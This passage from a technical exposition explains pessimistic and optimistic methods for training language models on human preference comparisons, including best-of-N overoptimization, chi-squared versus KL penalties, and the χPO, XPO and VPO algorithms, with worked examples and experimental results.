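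Most of the experiments likewise report final scores, sometimes with the size of the early drop. Regret also depends on how long the drop lasts. On one kitchen task, WSRL started with a success rate of 0.73, fell by 0.68 and finished at 0.93. Compared with keeping the pretrained policy, an episode at the lowest point loses 0.68 and an episode at the final level gains 0.20, so it takes 3.4 episodes at the final level to make up for each one at the lowest point. A user who needed the robot for only a short time would have done better to keep the pretrained policy, despite the higher final score.

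## Pessimism and optimism in training language models on preferences

Developers of language models also start from logged data. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat this process as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, every possible answer is an arm, and the recorded comparisons are the log. The logging policy, which wrote the answers that people compared, is usually an earlier version of the model called the reference policy.

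The usual assumption about the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward r, and a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73 percent of the time. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Almost no answer appears in the log twice, so the reward model has to extrapolate from similar answers, as a critic does for a robot's actions.

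### Best-of-N selection

A simple way to use a reward model is to sample N answers from the reference policy, score them and return the one with the highest score. This is the greedy rule applied to the sampled answers.

Suppose the reference policy answers a math question correctly 20 percent of the time, and another 1 percent of its answers contain a subtle mistake that the reward model overrates. The reward model scores these overrated answers 1, correct answers 0.9 and all other wrong answers 0. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any wrong one. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if its N samples include a correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

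| N | Average score of the returned answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 57% |
| 14 | 0.88 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 37% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.7% |

As more answers are sampled, the reward model's score keeps rising, but accuracy peaks at 14 answers and then falls sharply. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization. The reward model is fairly accurate on average, with a root-mean-square error of 0.11 over the reference policy's answers, but a large sample almost always includes an answer on which it makes one of its rare large errors.

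A short inequality limits the damage. Write C(π) for the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers y that a policy π gives, where π_ref is the reference policy. If π always gives the same answer, C(π) is one divided by that answer's share of the reference policy's output, just like the coverage ratio in a bandit. Write err for the root-mean-square error over reference answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the answers that π gives is at most

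√C(π) · err.

Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, so its average error is at most √N · err. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that its loss can grow at this rate, apart from logarithms. A larger N also makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, so the user has to compromise. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order err^(2/3), whereas the best achievable rate is √C · err, where C is the coverage of the policy one wants to match. With an err of 0.001 and good coverage, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N with the right N reaches the better rate if no answer is much more probable under the target policy than under the reference policy.

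### A pessimistic reward

Zhu and colleagues show that more comparisons don't always solve the problem, even when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their example with four answers, the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons n > 1, while a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. The greedy rule failed in the same way on the bandit whose second arm never had more than one record.

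As in linear bandits, the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues rates each policy by its worst value over an ellipsoid of plausible weights. The shape of the ellipsoid depends on the differences between the features of the compared answers, because a comparison gives no information about what the two answers share. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them doesn't show what the first feature is worth. A penalty calculated from the raw features would be extremely large for both answers, even though the first feature can't affect the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data, before calculating the penalty.

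Their method is minimax optimal up to constants for problems with a given level of coverage. But it needs fixed features, and they acknowledge that running it directly on a neural network may not be possible. They suggest that a penalty developers already use to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy serves the same purpose.

### Why the usual penalty protects less

That penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained policy's answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak, and recommend the chi-squared divergence, which depends on C(π), the average of the ratio without the logarithm.

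Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in a thousand to one half. The KL divergence is then 2.8 and C(π) is about 250, so the average error can be 16 times err. If the answer started at one in a million, the average error could be 500 times err, but the KL divergence would only about double, to 6.2, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

For the math question, it's possible to calculate the best policy under each penalty. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the KL policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/λ). The chi-squared policy is

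π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (score(y) − cut)/λ),

with the number cut chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1.

| λ | Correct answers, KL | Correct answers, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 90% |

With the best λ for each penalty, the figures are 90 and 95 percent. So the main advantage of chi-squared in this example is that setting λ too small does much less harm.

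Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that needs no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, so DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and trains the policy directly. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one function in DPO's objective. It maximizes the sum, over all comparisons in which a beat b, of

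log σ( λφ(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − λφ(π(b)/π_ref(b)) ), where φ(z) = z + log z

and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). DPO has φ(z) = log z. The extra z adds the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps the link between rewards and policies valid when probabilities are close to zero. χPO also caps the difference inside σ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the best KL policy can multiply an answer's probability by about 22,000, and the best policy under χPO's penalty by about 11.

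Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO with a suitable λ falls short of any policy π by at most order √(C(π)/n). As with LCB, the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, because lopsided comparisons carry little information. This factor is about 22,000 when R is 5. The best λ depends on C(π), which the user doesn't know, and a λ chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C(π) instead of its square root.

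An example with four answers illustrates how χPO differs from DPO. One answer makes up half of the reference policy's output and is worth 0.5. Two rare answers, each with probability 1/(2n), are worth 1 and 0, and the fourth is worth 0. The log may well contain neither rare answer, and the learner can then mistake the rare answer worth 0 for the best one. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.054, DPO loses 0.25 compared with always giving the common answer, and χPO loses less than 0.001. However, doubling λ reduces DPO's loss to 0.01 and raises χPO's to about 0.03, so DPO can do well in this example if λ is tuned. The proof that no λ is good enough for DPO in general uses a more complicated example.

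Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarize texts from the TL;DR dataset. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each summary beat a baseline, and the table shows the win rates averaged over three runs.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
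| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses a standard setup for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO is far more robust than DPO to long training and a small λ. But its penalty is stronger at the same λ, so part of its lead may come from that extra strength.

### Pessimism among sampled answers

The chi-squared policy can also replace best-of-N without further training. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm of Huang, Block and colleagues, samples N answers and uses their scores to estimate the value of cut. It then goes through sampled answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − cut)/λ), and returns the first it accepts.

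Here N determines only how closely the algorithm reproduces the chi-squared policy. On the math question with λ = 0.1, the chance of a correct answer approaches 94 percent as N grows, whereas with best-of-N it falls to zero. With λ = err/√C, the algorithm achieves the best possible rate, √C · err, once N is at least of order √C/err, up to logarithmic factors. Users don't know err or C, so they have to tune λ, but they no longer have to worry about sampling too many answers.

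Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models on school math (GSM8K), exam questions in math and chemistry (MMLU) and harder math problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N with 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
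|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the table uses its best λ but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N made the answers worse than no selection. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the other gaps are small because answers to these tasks are only right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case.

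### Exploring with new comparisons

When developers can collect new comparisons during training, unfamiliar answers become worth trying. Online DPO samples two answers from the current policy in each round, asks a person or another model which is better, and retrains on all the comparisons so far. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration because the method does nothing to encourage new kinds of answers.

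Online DPO provably can fail even with only two possible answers. If the reference policy almost never gives the better answer, that answer may never appear in a comparison. At λ = 0.01, there is a problem on which online DPO has a substantial chance of losing at least 1/8 in each of the first 134,000 rounds. This number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/λ.

Their own method, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy in each round. It then minimizes

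DPO loss + η · ( log π(y_1) + … + log π(y_t) ),

where y_1 to y_t are the reference answers so far and η is the weight of the new term. The term lowers the probability of familiar answers, which moves probability to others. It is a form of optimism because a policy in DPO also implies a set of rewards. If two policies fit the comparisons equally well, the one that gives familiar answers less often implies that something better exists elsewhere.

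With a suitable η, XPO finds a policy whose loss after T rounds is at most of order √(C_cov/T), ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the policy class and the range of rewards. C_cov measures coverage under the best possible data, so it can be small even when the reference policy covers good answers poorly. In the two-answer example, it is at most 2. In a proof-of-concept experiment, XPO performed as well as versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration, with significantly fewer comparisons.

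### One term with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use the same term for pessimism and optimism. Their method, VPO, chooses the rewards r that minimize

ℓ(r) − s · η · J(r).

Here ℓ(r) is the usual maximum-likelihood loss, and J(r) is the highest value, after the KL penalty, that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The sign s is +1, which favors rewards with a high J(r), when the learner can collect new comparisons, and −1 when it has only the logged data.

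Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so VPO sets the average reward of some fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to zero. The objective then becomes

DPO loss + s · η · λ · average of [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ],

with the average taken over answers y from π_cal. Offline, the term pulls the trained policy towards π_cal. Online, it pushes it away.

Suppose there are two answers, a familiar one, A, and a new one, B. The reference policy gives each half the time, π_cal always gives A, and λ is 1. In n comparisons, B has won w times. Setting the derivative to zero gives the probability that the trained policy gives B:

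w / (n − sη).

| Comparisons | Wins for B | Offline (s = −1), η = 1 | DPO | Online (s = +1), η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Offline VPO treats the log as if B had lost η more comparisons, and online VPO treats it as if B had lost η fewer. With no comparisons, the probability of B goes to 0 offline and to 1 online, just as LCB avoids an unrecorded arm and UCB tries it. With a fixed η, the adjustment shrinks as 1/n. The offline theorem of Cen and colleagues sets η to √n, so the adjustment shrinks as 1/√n, like a confidence radius. But offline VPO lowers the probability of B only because π_cal gives A. If π_cal always gave B, offline VPO would favor B and online VPO would favor A.

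The theory for VPO's offline version is weaker than for χPO. The bound of Cen and colleagues depends on how well the log covers the policy VPO chooses, which is the kind of requirement pessimism is meant to remove. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that this type of objective can fail even when the log covers a good policy, unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack. Online, VPO's regret grows as √T, but its bound contains a factor exponential in 1/λ that is absent from XPO's bound.

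In the offline experiments, Cen and colleagues trained three language models, including Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on science questions from ARC-Challenge. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. In the online experiments, they started with Zephyr-7B-SFT, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 8.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. After a first stage of DPO, they ran three rounds of VPO with new comparisons. They took the DPO results from earlier work.

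| Round | VPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

VPO's lead of two points disappeared after the first round. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, VPO was slightly ahead after the third round, 7.61 to 7.46. These results show at most a small benefit from optimism on standard tests. The results were more favorable on summarization, where the optimistic version's win rate fluctuated more at first but ended above online DPO's, and the larger of two values of η did better.

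### Measuring uncertainty and counting rounds

No known confidence bound provably holds for the reward a large neural network assigns to a single answer. The methods of Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they require fixed features. χPO and InferenceTimePessimism use the distance from the reference policy instead. If two answers have the same score and the same reference probability, InferenceTimePessimism treats them alike, even if the log has hundreds of comparisons of similar answers for one and none for the other. An ensemble of reward models could distinguish them, but its members can share errors.

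The guarantees also rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is then not enough. They construct two problems that no learner can distinguish using the log, however long it is, and any learner falls short of the goal by a fixed amount on at least one of them. The learner also needs comparisons between an answer and its possible rivals to know that none of them beats it.

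XPO and online VPO depend on the number of training rounds only through η, which their theorems set in advance from the total, T. Neither lowers η as the end approaches, although the finite-horizon Gittins index gives no bonus for uncertainty in the last round. In VPO, the optimistic term loses influence as comparisons accumulate, regardless of how many rounds remain. In XPO, the term grows with the data, so its relative weight stays the same throughout training.

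In a simulated bandit with ten answers, online VPO had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later, so a developer who could run only 50 rounds would have done better without the optimistic term. Cen and colleagues leave it to future work to find rules for adapting η.
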